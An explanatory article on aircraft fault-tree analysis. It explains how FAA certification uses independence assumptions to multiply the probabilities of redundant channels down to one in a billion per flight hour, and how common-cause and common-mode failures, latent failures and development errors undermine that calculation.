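# Independence assumptions and common-mode failures in aircraft fault trees

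## What is a fault tree, and why is the target one in a billion?

A fault tree is a diagram for working out how a system could fail. An engineer writes one unwanted event at the top, such as the loss of all rudder control on an airliner, and works down to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. Aircraft makers use fault trees to show regulators that the worst failures of an aircraft's systems are rare enough to accept. For a failure that would kill people on board, the usual target is about one in a billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

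A single flight computer or hydraulic pump is far less reliable than that. Designers therefore install several channels, each able to perform the same function, and safety engineers multiply the channels' failure probabilities together to reach the one-in-a-billion figure. The multiplication is valid only if the channels fail independently. If one cause can disable all of them, the calculated probability can be too low by a factor of thousands, and the calculation will not reveal the error.

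### Failure conditions and severity classes

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies airliners in the United States, and section 25.1309 of its airworthiness standards governs their systems. A manufacturer can show compliance by following the method in the FAA's advisory circular AC 25.1309-1B, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), or it may propose another method.

The analysis starts from failure conditions. A failure condition is a state of the aircraft, caused by one or more failures or errors, that affects the aircraft, its occupants or other people. Failures include malfunctions as well as losses of function, so an airspeed display has failed if it goes blank or shows the wrong speed. Mistakes by pilots, mechanics or designers are errors. They may cause failures, but the FAA does not count them as failures.

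The manufacturer sorts every failure condition into one of five classes by the severity of its effects. The more severe the class, the rarer the condition has to be.

| Class | Typical effects | Allowed probability, in words | Allowed average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement | No requirement |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some physical discomfort | Probable | On the order of 10⁻³ or less |
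| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, physical distress, possibly injuries | Remote | On the order of 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, a crew too burdened to rely on, serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | On the order of 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less |

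The words in the third column describe what a fleet should experience. A remote condition may occur several times across a number of aircraft of one type, and an extremely remote one a few times in the life of the whole fleet. An extremely improbable condition is one nobody expects to occur in the whole life of all aircraft of the type. Engineers normally get the figure in the last column by calculating the probability of the condition on a flight of average length and dividing by the length of that flight in hours. The phrase "on the order of" allows some leeway, so the FAA may accept a result up to three times the limit in the two rarest categories, because component failure-rate data are seldom precise.

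In safety assessments, "multiple" deaths means two or more. Transport Canada, the Canadian regulator, wanted any death to make a condition catastrophic. The FAA declined in *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the final rule that accompanied the new circular, saying the change would break with established practice and the European definition. The hazardous class, which falls between major and catastrophic, is new in American rules. The circular's predecessor, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988), had only minor, major and catastrophic conditions, while European regulators already used the hazardous class.

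### Reading a fault tree

Suppose that three channels compute the commands for a control surface, and that any one of them is enough. Each channel consists of a computer and its own power supply. The fault tree for losing the function looks like this:

```
Loss of the function  [AND]
├── Channel A fails  [OR]
│   ├── Computer A fails
│   └── Supply A fails
├── Channel B fails  [OR]
│   ├── Computer B fails
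│   └── Supply B fails
└── Channel C fails  [OR]
    ├── Computer C fails
    └── Supply C fails
```

The top event sits above an AND gate, whose output fails only if all its inputs fail, so the aircraft loses the function only if channels A, B and C all fail. Each channel sits above an OR gate, where one failed input is enough, so a channel fails if its computer or its supply fails.

An engineer can read the minimal cut sets off the tree's gates. A minimal cut set is a set of failures that together cause the unwanted event, with none that could be left out. Here each channel can fail in two ways, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 minimal cut sets of three failures each. One is "computer A, supply B, computer C". Adding the failure of supply C gives a set that still causes loss of the function but is not minimal, because the extra failure is not needed.

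Now let one supply, P, feed all three computers. The drawing hardly changes, because a power failure still appears under each of the three OR gates. The logic changes completely. Write A, B and C for the failures of the three computers:

(A or P) and (B or P) and (C or P) = (A and B and C) or P

The eight minimal cut sets have become two. One contains the three computers, and the other contains only P. An engineer who entered the three power failures as separate events, each with its own small probability, would still find eight sets of three and would wrongly conclude that the aircraft could survive any two failures, when it could not survive the failure of P.

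Once the minimal cut sets are known, the engineer estimates a probability for each and adds them up. The FAA gives a worked example with seven minimal cut sets, six with two events and one with three. Their probabilities add up to about 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ for a flight of two and a half hours, or roughly 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, just inside the limit for a catastrophic condition. Three of the sets are still unacceptable under separate FAA limits on latent failures, which nobody detects and no system announces when they occur. The limits apply to how likely such a failure may be and how much risk may remain once it has happened.

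### Common-cause and common-mode failure

Suppose someone sets two alarm clocks, and each fails on one night in a hundred. Multiplying the probabilities suggests that both will fail on one night in ten thousand. But both clocks run off the same household circuit, so a power cut disables both. This is a common-cause failure, in which two or more elements fail from one shared cause. If both clocks go dark, it is also a common-mode failure, in which the elements fail in the same way. If one goes dark while the other restarts from midnight and rings three hours late, the failures share a cause but not a mode. The difference matters when channels check each other, because two clocks that are wrong by the same amount still agree, and comparing them reveals no error.

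In an aircraft, the shared causes of failure are more varied. The FAA asks manufacturers to consider causes such as fragments from a burst rotating part, leaking fluid, a local fire, excessive voltage, the loss of a power supply, the failure of a sensor that feeds several systems, and mistakes in requirements, design, manufacture or maintenance. The list the FAA published in 1988 included "bogus parts" but not the shared sensor.

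The FAA defines redundancy as the presence of more than one *independent* means of accomplishing a function. By that definition, the two alarm clocks are not redundant, at least against power cuts, and neither are the three computers on supply P.

### Where 10⁻⁹ comes from

The number goes back to Concorde. The FAA gives its history in Appendix A of the 2024 circular. In the 1960s British regulators needed a standard for the new supersonic airliner, and they began from the accident record as they understood it: about one severe accident per million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour. They estimated, roughly, that a tenth of those accidents came from the design of aircraft systems. The Concorde standard should therefore keep severe accidents from that source below

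10⁻⁶ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷ per flight hour.

This was a limit on all catastrophic failure conditions taken together. The standard gave no figure for any individual one, although it did give figures for the less severe classes. During certification the regulators found the collective limit impractical, because checking it meant analysing every hazard on the aircraft and summing the results. They assumed instead that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions arising from its systems, and gave each an equal share:

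10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The British wrote this into their general airworthiness requirements. The FAA adopted it in its first circular on the subject, *System Design Analysis* (1982), which assigned a probability of 10⁻⁹ to events "so unlikely that they need not be considered to ever occur", unless engineering judgment required otherwise.

Every input to this derivation is a round number, and two of the three are openly estimates or assumptions, since nobody counted the hundred conditions. A modern airliner with several hundred conditions, each exactly at its limit, would together exceed the original 10⁻⁷. An imaginary fleet of a thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for thirty years, would accumulate 90 million hours. One failure condition at exactly 10⁻⁹ would be expected 0.09 times in the life of that fleet, which fits the phrase "extremely improbable" well enough,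 but a hundred such conditions together would be expected nine times.

The FAA has kept its probability values, including 10⁻⁹, unchanged since Concorde, arguing that aircraft built by fail-safe design, with numbers and engineering judgment used together, have had an acceptable safety record in service. It does not present 10⁻⁹ as an accident-rate goal or a forecast. The safety record supports the whole method much more strongly than it supports the number alone, since nobody has certified a generation of airliners on the number without fail-safe design.

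### Two separate requirements

Fail-safe design, in which the designer assumes a failure will happen and arranges the aircraft to survive it, is older than the one-in-a-billion target. For years the FAA judged aircraft systems by what it called the "single fault" criterion. The FAA says that in 1970, as systems grew more complex and more critical, it revised the rules to cover multiple faults too. Probabilities were introduced to deal with combinations of faults, because no design would be acceptable if everything were assumed to fail at once.

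Both ideas now stand side by side in § 25.1309(b)(1), as the FAA amended it with effect from 26 September 2024. A catastrophic failure condition

- must be extremely improbable, and
- must not result from a single failure.

A design can meet either requirement and break the other. In the example of three computers on one supply, the manufacturer might have excellent data showing that the supply fails once in ten billion hours. The design would easily meet the numerical target but still be unacceptable, because one failure loses the function. Another design might have three channels that share nothing but are so unreliable that all three would be lost together once in a hundred million hours. No single failure would be catastrophic, but the design would exceed the numerical limit by a factor of ten.

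British regulators gave the catastrophic class no figure in the Concorde standard because no single failure, whatever its probability, should foreseeably lead to a catastrophe. When they later introduced 10⁻⁹, they did not apply it to single failures. In 1988 the FAA told manufacturers to assume the failure of any single element during any one flight "regardless of its probability". It added that even an extensive service record without the failure could never be enough. The imaginary fleet above helps to explain why. It flies less than a tenth of a billion hours in its entire working life, so even a perfect record would be weak evidence for a rate of 10⁻⁹. If a single failure could cause a catastrophe, the whole safety case would rest on one such estimate, and no second channel would save the aircraft if the estimate were wrong.

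During the 2024 rulemaking, Airbus, Bombardier and Transport Canada objected to the FAA's treatment of single failures in a neighbouring rule, § 25.302, which covers how system failures affect the loads on an aircraft's structure. They argued that a manufacturer should not have to evaluate a single failure if it had shown the failure to be extremely improbable. Boeing agreed with the FAA that probability should make no difference. The FAA kept single failures in the rule, citing consistency with § 25.1309 and its own long-standing position. It also said that leaving them out would reduce safety, but gave no figures. The corresponding European rule does not explicitly mention single failures.

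The exceptions are narrow. The FAA will disregard a failure if any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude that it would not occur, but manufacturers may not use probabilities to show this. The FAA may also accept a single failure that is catastrophic only in extremely remote conditions. Section 25.1309(b) does not apply to jammed flight controls or certain single brake failures, because other rules cover them.

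### What counts as a single failure

The FAA counts several failures together as a "single failure" if they "cannot be shown to be independent from each other", for example because they share a cause. While the rule was in draft, Transport Canada pointed out that a bird strike can be a common cause but is not a failure in the FAA's vocabulary, and asked what "common causes" was meant to cover. The FAA responded by adopting the definition that one of its industry advisory groups had recommended.

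Under this definition, the manufacturer must prove that failures are independent. Suppose that the three computers in the first version of the tree, which has three separate power supplies, run the same software. The channels share no parts, and every minimal cut set contains at least three failures, but a software mistake could stop all three computers at once. Unless the manufacturer can show that the computers fail independently, their three failures count as a single failure, which § 25.1309(b)(1) does not allow to be catastrophic, however small the product of the three probabilities. The FAA warns that the independence behind such calculations "may not exist in the practical sense", and it expects separate studies of the installation, outside hazards and common modes to establish independence before anyone relies on multiplying the probabilities.

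## How does multiplying redundant channels reach one in a billion?

The calculation starts from a failure rate, the number of failures to expect per hour of operation. Suppose a single channel has a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, or one failure in ten thousand hours. Engineers write the rate as λ (lambda) and usually treat it as constant, so that a unit with 5,000 hours behind it is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one. The FAA accepts a constant rate for the middle of a component's life, after early manufacturing faults have shown themselves and before wear sets in. The probability that the unit fails within t hours is then

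P = 1 − e^(−λt)

When λt is below about 0.1, it is close enough to use in place of the exact formula. For one hour at a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, the exact formula gives 0.000099995 and λt gives 0.0001.

Now put channels side by side, all of them working at take-off, and let the function survive as long as one channel does. If the channels fail independently, the probability of losing them all on a one-hour flight is

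- 10⁻⁴ with one channel,
- 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸ with two,
- 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻¹² with three.

An ordinary channel that fails once every ten thousand hours has a failure probability of about 10⁻⁴ per hour. Multiplying these probabilities gives 10⁻⁸ for two channels, which is ten times the catastrophic limit of 10⁻⁹, and 10⁻¹² for three, which is a thousand times below it.

### Longer flights and the average hour

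On a five-hour flight each channel has five times as long to fail, so its probability of failure rises to 5 × 10⁻⁴. The limit is per flight hour, so the engineer multiplies the channels' probabilities and then divides the product by five.

| Channels | Loss on a one-hour flight | Loss on a five-hour flight | Average per hour of the five-hour flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
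| Two | 10⁻⁸ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Three | 10⁻¹² | 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The hourly figure for a single channel does not depend on the length of the flight. On the five-hour flight, it is five times higher for two channels and twenty-five times higher for three, because a channel lost in the first hour stays lost for the remaining four. With two channels, the chance of losing the function is 10⁻⁸ during the first hour and 9 × 10⁻⁸ during the fifth. The 5 × 10⁻⁸ in the table is the average over all five hours.

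The FAA defines the average probability per flight hour as the number of times a failure condition is expected to occur over the life of all aircraft of a type, divided by the total hours those aircraft will fly. A manufacturer can estimate this by dividing the risk on an average flight by the flight's duration. If some flights might begin with something already broken, the manufacturer first averages the risk over many flights.

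Dividing a failure's probability by the flight's duration can understate the risk if the failure is dangerous only briefly. Suppose a failure is dangerous only during landing and has a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight. Averaged over a ten-hour flight, that is 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is below the limit, even though a long cruise does not make the landing safer. For conditions tied to one phase of flight, the FAA therefore has the manufacturer divide by one hour regardless of the flight's length, which leaves the figure at 5 × 10⁻⁹. Using an average flight length can also be misleading when the danger grows with time in the air. A slow fluid leak, for example, may be harmless on a flight of average length but critical on a longer one, so the manufacturer has to model a more representative flight.

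### Failures that nobody notices

A backup that operates only when something else breaks may stay broken for weeks without anyone noticing. The important quantity is its exposure time, the period between one confirmation that it works and the next. The exposure time is one flight for a channel that the crew can see working at the start of every flight, and the interval between checks for a hidden backup.

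Take a backup that fails at 10⁻⁵ per hour and that mechanics check every 100 hours. Just before a check, the probability that it has failed is

10⁻⁵ × 100 = 10⁻³,

or one in a thousand. Combine it with an active failure, meaning one that takes effect at once, at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour. The aircraft loses both at a rate of

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The probability of failure is one in a thousand only at the worst moment in the cycle, just before the next check. It is close to zero right after a check, and its average over the interval is half the maximum. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), a manual written for NASA, gives this average for a standby component. The FAA's worked example uses the maximum, a cautious choice that roughly doubles its answer.

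The interval between checks matters as much as the reliability of the part. If the crew could test this backup before every one-hour flight, the probability of the combined failure would fall to 10⁻¹¹. If mechanics tested it only every 10,000 hours, the probability would rise to about 10⁻⁷. If the aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year for thirty years and the backup was never tested, the probability that the backup had failed by the end would be 0.59.

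The timing of checks can also make the multiplication inaccurate. Suppose there are two such backups, and mechanics check both on the same day every 100 hours. Each has an average probability of 5 × 10⁻⁴ of being failed, so multiplying the averages gives 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ for both. The correct average is 3.3 × 10⁻⁷, a third higher, because both backups are most likely to have failed in the same hours, just before the check. If the mechanics stagger the checks by 50 hours, the figure drops to about 2.1 × 10⁻⁷. The backups in this example share no parts or causes of failure. Only the check schedule links them, and multiplying the two averages ignores that link. Calculating the combined probability for each flight and then averaging, as the FAA describes, avoids the mistake.

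### The 1/1000 criterion and the limits on pairs

The FAA would rather have no hidden failures that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic condition. The manufacturer must first eliminate them as far as is practical, for instance with a monitor that detects the failure and alerts the crew. Where it can't reasonably do so, it must shorten the exposure time by design. The FAA prefers power-up self-tests and pilot checks to maintenance tasks at long intervals. The manufacturer can show that it has done enough by keeping the failure rate multiplied by the exposure time at or below 1/1000, or by demonstrating that the failure would not stay hidden for more than one flight. For the backup in the example above, with its 100-hour check, the failure rate multiplied by the exposure time is exactly 1/1000.

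The FAA accepts a longer interval, with the check done in a proper workshop, when meeting the criterion would require mechanics to take apart a complicated assembly on the flight line, where they could easily put it back together wrongly. The manufacturer must still keep the exposure as short as it can.

Stricter limits apply when just two failures are enough for a catastrophe and either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show that adding a monitor or a further layer of redundancy is impractical. After that, three numerical conditions apply together:

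- With the hidden failure assumed to be present, the active failures that would complete the catastrophe must together have a rate on the order of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour or less.
- The hidden failures that could combine with any one active failure must together have a probability of no more than 1/1000.
- The whole failure condition must still be on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less.

Multiplication alone would allow a design that pairs an active failure at 10⁻³ per hour with a hidden failure at a probability of 10⁻⁶, because the product is 10⁻⁹ per hour. But an aircraft with the hidden failure would be about a thousand hours from disaster on average, and nobody would know. The first condition rules that design out. A manufacturer also can't use the first two allowances in full, because 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻³ is 10⁻⁸, which is ten times too high. If the hidden failure has a probability of 10⁻³,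 the active failure rate must be at most about 10⁻⁶ per hour. If the active failure rate is 10⁻⁵ per hour, the hidden failure must have a probability of at most about 10⁻⁴.

In an FAA example with seven minimal cut sets, the total probability is acceptable, but three of the sets break these limits. The example assumes a flight of two and a half hours. The most probable set combines an active failure at 10⁻⁷ per hour with a hidden failure at 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour that mechanics check for only every 1,000 hours. The probability of the hidden failure therefore reaches 4 × 10⁻³, four times the allowance. Checking every 250 hours would reduce it to the allowance.

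The second set contributes only half as much risk, but its active failure has a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, twice what the first condition permits. Extra checks would not help, because the manufacturer has to assume that the hidden failure has already happened. The third set's active failure has a rate of exactly 10⁻⁵ per hour and would pass alone, but the set shares its hidden failure with the second. The two active rates are therefore added, and their sum of 3 × 10⁻⁵ exceeds the limit. To make both sets comply, the designer needs more reliable parts, a monitor that reveals the hidden failure, or another layer of protection.

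### How precise are the inputs?

Nobody knows component failure rates as precisely as a result like 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ suggests. The FAA partly allows for this by accepting results up to three times the limit (twice for remote conditions), so a catastrophic condition calculated at 3 × 10⁻⁹ may still pass. The agency may accept a larger excess in particular cases at very low probabilities, where many features of the analysis affect the answer.

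If a channel's true failure rate is three times the estimate, the calculated probability of losing two identical channels is too low by a factor of nine, and that of losing three is too low by a factor of 27. On the five-hour flight, three channels at 3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour would come to about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, still inside the limit. At ten times the estimated rate they would come to 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, well over it. Errors in the rates of three different components might partly cancel, but three identical channels share one estimate, so any error in it is cubed.

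Errors of that size are plausible. Stamatelatos and colleagues reproduce some of the failure-rate data behind a Space Shuttle risk assessment. One entry covers leaks from a burst disk, a seal designed to rupture under pressure, in the Shuttle's auxiliary power units. It gives a rate of 2.55 × 10⁻⁵ per hour with an error factor of 15. The analysts therefore thought the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a fifteenth of their median estimate to fifteen times it. The entry lists zero failures and zero exposure, which suggests that the rate came largely from expert judgment. If three such parts were in parallel and the true rate were at the top of the range, the calculated probability of losing all three would be 15³ = 3,375 times what the median estimate implied.

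The FAA leaves the remedy to the manufacturer, which has to justify its data and assumptions. If the manufacturer cannot validate critical data or assumptions, it should add margin to the analysis or the design, or show that the conclusion holds across the range of uncertainty.

Stamatelatos and colleagues are blunter in the NASA handbook. In their advice on checking a finished fault tree, they call results of 10⁻⁹ or lower "fictitious" and say that they generally show only that the analyst has missed more likely ways for the event to happen. This warning applies to any fault tree and is in tension with a regulation that routinely calls for such results, but it is fair. If the engineer in the three-channel example had overlooked one cause with a probability of only 10⁻⁸ per hour, that cause would be four hundred times as likely as everything in the tree combined.

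### The term that multiplication replaces

For any two events, related or not, the probability that both happen is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

The last term, P(B given A), is the probability of B when A has happened. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission manual on which NASA based its own, states the rule without requiring the events to be independent, because it holds whether or not they are. The engineer assumes independence by replacing P(B given A) with P(B), which amounts to claiming that the failure of channel A doesn't change the probability that channel B fails.

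If two channels on the five-hour flight are independent, P(B given A) equals P(B), or 5 × 10⁻⁴, and the probability of losing both is the 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ in the table. If whatever stops A always stops B, P(B given A) is 1, and the probability of losing both is 5 × 10⁻⁴, the same as for one channel. In that case the second channel adds weight and cost but no safety, and the multiplied figure is too low by a factor of 2,000. Real channels lie between these extremes, and beta factors are one way to estimate where.

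In the tree with three computers and three power supplies, the replacement happens at the top:

```
Loss of the function  [AND]
│     exact:  P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)
│     used:   P(A) × P(B) × P(C)        <-- replacement made here
├── Channel A fails  [OR]   P(computer A) + P(supply A)
├── Channel B fails  [OR]   P(computer B) + P(supply B)
└── Channel C fails  [OR]   P(computer C) + P(supply C)
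```

Most fault-tree software works from the minimal cut sets instead of working through the tree gate by gate. It multiplies the probabilities within each set and adds the results, so in this tree it replaces a joint probability with a product eight times, once for each set of three failures. Neither the drawing nor the printout shows where this happens. Stamatelatos and colleagues write the probability of a cut set as "simply the product" of the probabilities of its events.

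The OR gates also use a shortcut, but it is harmless. Adding the failure probabilities of computer A and supply A double-counts flights on which both fail, so the sum can be too high but never too low, however closely the two failures are related. At an AND gate, however, the product of the probabilities is too low whenever one failure makes another more likely.

Fault trees can include the exact conditional probability. Stamatelatos and colleagues give an example for an explosion of hydrazine, a rocket fuel, in which an AND gate combines three events: a leak occurs, the leak is large enough to explode *given that there is a leak*, and the fuel ignites *given a leak of that size*. The engineer writes each condition into the event's description and assigns the matching probability. For redundant channels, the event is usually written as "channel B fails", with no condition, and the engineer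 calculates P(B) from the equipment's ordinary failure rate.

The FAA lets manufacturers assume that a fire starts in a cargo compartment about 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ times per flight hour. If an unsuppressed fire counts as catastrophic, the extinguishing system can be out of action in about one fire in 35 before the combined rate exceeds 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The calculation requires the probability that the system is broken during a fire. This may be higher than the rate found in routine checks, because heat may damage the wiring that triggers the system. The FAA tells manufacturers who combine an outside event with a system failure to make sure that the two are independent or to account for the dependence.

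## How is the independence of the channels checked?

Manufacturers check independence with three analyses: zonal safety analysis, particular risk analysis and common mode analysis. SAE International, an engineering standards body, describes all three in ARP4761A, its December 2023 guide to aircraft safety assessment. Engineers use the analyses to find out whether they could validly multiply the channels' probabilities, not to calculate another probability.

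### Neighbouring equipment and outside events

Two systems that are unconnected on every circuit diagram may still run side by side behind the same panel. To check for such shared locations, engineers carry out a zonal safety analysis. They divide the aircraft into compartments, such as the nose, the wings and the equipment bays, and examine everything in each one. They check that the installation follows the design rules, that a failure in one system would not damage nearby systems, and that a mechanic's mistake would not cause wider harm. The FAA also wants them to consider the choices that individual installers make, such as where to route a cable bundle and how to support it.

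*On the Use of Qualitative Methods for Common Cause Analysis* (Johansson, Tengroth and Hjelmstedt, 2014) describes how Saab checks independence in military aircraft. Saab used to inspect a finished prototype, but the crowded spaces were hard to see into and corrections were expensive. On newer projects, its engineers inspect the computer model before the aircraft is built. They found batteries so close to a fuel tank that overheating could have caused an explosion, and coolant pipes inside fuel tanks, where a leak could have made the engine flame out. Two other findings concerned redundancy. Hydraulic lines that should have been kept apart ran through the same clamp, and there were too few wiring ducts to separate the signals of redundant functions. Saab rerouted the lines and added ducts. A fault tree would probably have missed the clamp, because it plays no part in the hydraulic function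 and an engineer working from schematics has no reason to include it.

A particular risk analysis starts from an event outside the systems, such as a bird strike, a burst tyre, lightning, a fire or a fragment from a disintegrating rotor. For each event, engineers work out what it would damage immediately and what effects would follow. For a burst tyre, for instance, they would check which pipes and cables the debris could reach and whether any two of them serve the same function.

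The FAA's examples of shared causes cut across all three analyses. Grouped by kind, they are:

| Kind of cause | Examples |
|---|---|
| Physical damage | Bursting pressure vessels or rotating parts other than engines and propellers, pressure differences, structural failures that are not catastrophic in themselves, local fires, leaking fluids |
| Faults in a shared service | Loss of a power supply or its return path, excessive voltage, loss of cooling or other environmental control, overheat protection that disconnects several units |
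| Shared information | Failure of a sensor that supplies data to several systems |
| Human error | Mistakes in requirements, design, implementation, manufacture, installation, maintenance, or flight and ground crew operations |
| Other | Physical or environmental interactions among parts, events outside the system or the aircraft |

The overheat entry shows that protective devices can also be shared causes. If a bay gets hot enough to trip several cut-outs, the aircraft loses units that were still working.

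Besides failures shared by parallel channels, the FAA asks manufacturers to guard against causes that disable a system together with its safeguard. One of its examples is an intermittent short circuit in a signal path, which can defeat the monitor watching that signal. Engineers who list only the most common ways each component fails could easily miss such a fault. The FAA suggests using the fault tree to find where an obscure failure could defeat an otherwise safe design, and examining those places more closely.

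### One AND gate from start to finish

Common mode analysis checks the independence assumed in the fault tree. Every AND gate implies that the events below it are independent, and the manufacturer records the important assumptions as independence principles. It then adapts a general table of questions in ARP4761A into a questionnaire for the project and applies it to each principle. If a principle does not hold, the engineers must remove the weakness or justify it.

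The example here comes from the Certification Management Team's *Interpretation harmonization addressing Common Modes Errors in Critical Systems in Large Aircraft* (2025), a report by specialists from the Brazilian, European, US and Canadian aviation authorities. It concerns an imaginary system for the flaps, the panels that extend from the wings for take-off and landing. One computer runs the system and has two lanes. The command lane orders the motor to turn and the brake to release, and the monitor lane has to enable both actions. The catastrophic failure condition is loss of the flaps without any warning to the crew. In simplified form, the tree is:

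```
Flaps lost without warning  [AND]
├── Flaps do not move  [OR]
│   ├── Motor command or motor enable lost
│   ├── Brake release command lost      (command lane)
│   └── Brake release enable lost       (monitor lane)
└── Crew gets no warning  [OR]
    ├── Cockpit alerting fails
    ├── Fault reporting fails           (monitor lane)
    └── "Flaps unresponsive" check fails (monitor lane)
```

The AND gate's independence principle is that the flap alerts must be independent of the flap command function. For this example, the questions in the questionnaire reduce to whether a single mistake in requirements, design or implementation could affect both sides of the gate.

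The engineers examine the minimal cut sets one at a time. One set combines a software error in the command lane, which stops the brake from releasing, with a software error in the monitor lane, which stops the fault report. The authorities find this pair acceptable because the two programs perform different functions, have separate development records and run on different processors. They add that shared development tools, libraries and models would still need checking.

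Another cut set combines loss of the brake release enable with loss of the check that detects unresponsive flaps. Both functions run on the monitor lane's processor. The tree shows two events, but one design error in that processor could cause both, leaving the flaps stuck and the crew unaware. The authorities reject the design, and the manufacturer has to change the architecture or add protection.

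They do not specify the new design. Moving the check to the command lane would not be enough, because that lane's processor handles the brake release command, and an error there could again stop both the flaps and the warning. Putting the check on a third processor of a different design would prevent a single processor error from stopping both.

Some weaknesses in independence are accepted without a redesign. Johansson and colleagues examined an AND gate in an electrical system where an emergency battery could be switched on automatically or by hand. They checked the assumption that no single failure would disable both methods, using a checklist that covered shared technology, software, connectors, location, wire routing, manufacturer and environment. They found two circuit breakers of the same technology from the same manufacturer. Saab accepted them because the supplier had documented the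 relevant failures and the failure rates met the design requirements.

That justification is weak because a breaker's failure rate gives only P(A), while the AND gate also depends on P(B given A). Two breakers from one faulty batch could fail together even if each has an excellent average record. The published extract also lists a faulty battery as a cause of losing either method, yet it records no common items. The analysts may have dealt with the battery elsewhere, but the extract does not explain the omission.

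Checking every pair is a large job. Lanzani, Uliano and Scattolini (2024), in *Integration of Commonalities in the Paradigm of Model-Based Safety Analysis in Aerospace*, used software to write an independence requirement for every pair of failures that appear together in a minimal cut set. A flight control design with two control computers produced 657 requirements, and one with three produced 1,607. The third computer barely reduced the number of pairs that formed a cut set on their own, from 628 to 601. For each of those pairs, one shared cause would be enough to bring about a hazardous or catastrophic condition.

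Lanzani and colleagues also propose ways of sorting the pairs, such as assuming that no internal fault common to two components would silence one and make the other give false data. This would rule out six pairs in the smaller design and 93 in the larger one. The assumption is reasonable for internal faults, but a power interruption could have that effect, as with the two alarm clocks. Lanzani and colleagues offer the rule as an aid to designers, not as proof of independence.

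### Is careful development enough?

The hazard in the rejected flap design was a possible development error rather than a broken part. Such an error would be present in every copy of the processor from its first flight. Engineers used to find these errors by testing a system exhaustively. The FAA accepts that this may be impossible for complex systems, because nobody can list all their states or run all the tests. Manufacturers of such systems may instead use development assurance, which is planned, documented work to find and correct errors, with more rigour where the consequences are worse.

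Regulators and manufacturers have long argued over whether disciplined development makes a dangerous error unlikely enough, or whether the aircraft must also be able to survive an error that gets through. The four authorities applied different criteria, and the differences were most awkward for fly-by-wire controls, in which computers and electrical signals replace direct mechanical links between the pilot and the control surfaces. Manufacturers complained that after one authority gave its approval, they faced long discussions with the next. A group of specialists met between February 2022 and April 2025 to settle on a common interpretation, and wrote the 2025 report.

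The Certification Management Team describes the disagreement without saying who took which side. The case for relying on development assurance rests partly on the wording of the rules, which forbid a catastrophic single *failure*. The FAA says that errors are not failures, and the guidance is not explicit about the consequences of a single development error. The practical arguments are that extra protection makes a system more complex, which gives designers more opportunities to make mistakes, and that some functions are hard to specify in two different ways. The authorities concede this last point for flight control laws, the formulas that turn a pilot's inputs into movements of the control surfaces.

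The case for error tolerance is that one error can stop every channel, which the FAA treats as a single failure. Development assurance can make an error less likely, but it does not limit the damage if one gets through. Errors that remain are also the hardest to anticipate, since they appear only under particular combinations of inputs, system states, weather or crew actions that the developers probably never considered and so never tested. The authorities describe tolerance as protection against "unknowns".

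One reply to the argument about complexity is that a fly-by-wire system is already so complex that one more protective feature may add relatively little. The authorities accept that the feature could introduce new errors, but expect each error to do less harm in a more tolerant system. They give no data for this, and whether it is true must depend on the design. A simple backup that uses few sensors is much more likely to help than a second system as complicated as the first.

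The four authorities decided that error minimization and error tolerance are both necessary, so a manufacturer cannot use one in place of the other. Error minimization is work that makes errors less likely to remain in the certified design. Error tolerance is a property of the design that lessens the consequences when an error appears.

The authorities expect manufacturers to eliminate catastrophic single failures, but they accept that a complex design may not be able to tolerate every development error. Manufacturers have to keep the parts exposed to such errors to a practical minimum.

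### Four kinds of independence

Whether two channels are independent depends on which shared cause is being considered. Industry guidance distinguishes four kinds of independence, which the authorities relate to minimization and tolerance as follows.

| Kind | What is separate | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Process independence | The people who do the work and the people who check it | Error minimization |
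| Item development independence | The design of the software or electronics in each channel | Error tolerance |
| Functional independence | The functions themselves, with different requirements | Error tolerance |
| Physical independence | Locations, cable routes and pipes | Protection from damage, with little bearing on development errors |

Suppose two teams write separate programs from the same requirements and use different compilers, the tools that translate source code into processor instructions. A compiler fault should affect only one channel. So should a mistake in one team's code, although researchers have had to test by experiment how well separate teams avoid making the same mistakes. If the requirements are wrong, both teams may build the same error into their programs.

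Functional independence reduces the risk that both channels share an error in their requirements. For example, the backup could behave more simply than the main channel, use fewer sensors or process their signals differently. Rewriting the same requirement as a diagram does not make the channels functionally independent, because the intended behaviour is still the same. The authorities prefer designers to build in error tolerance at a high level of the design, where one measure can cover many sources of error, whereas a second compiler protects against little besides compiler faults.

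### Error trees without probabilities

A manufacturer can build an error fault tree to find the exposed parts of a design. It has the same gates as an ordinary fault tree, but the events at the bottom are development errors, such as a mistake in the requirements for the motor command. The engineers extract the minimal cut sets and examine the single errors and the combinations, since two entries in a combination may be the same error, as happened in the flap computer. They also work upwards from shared resources to find anything the tree missed.

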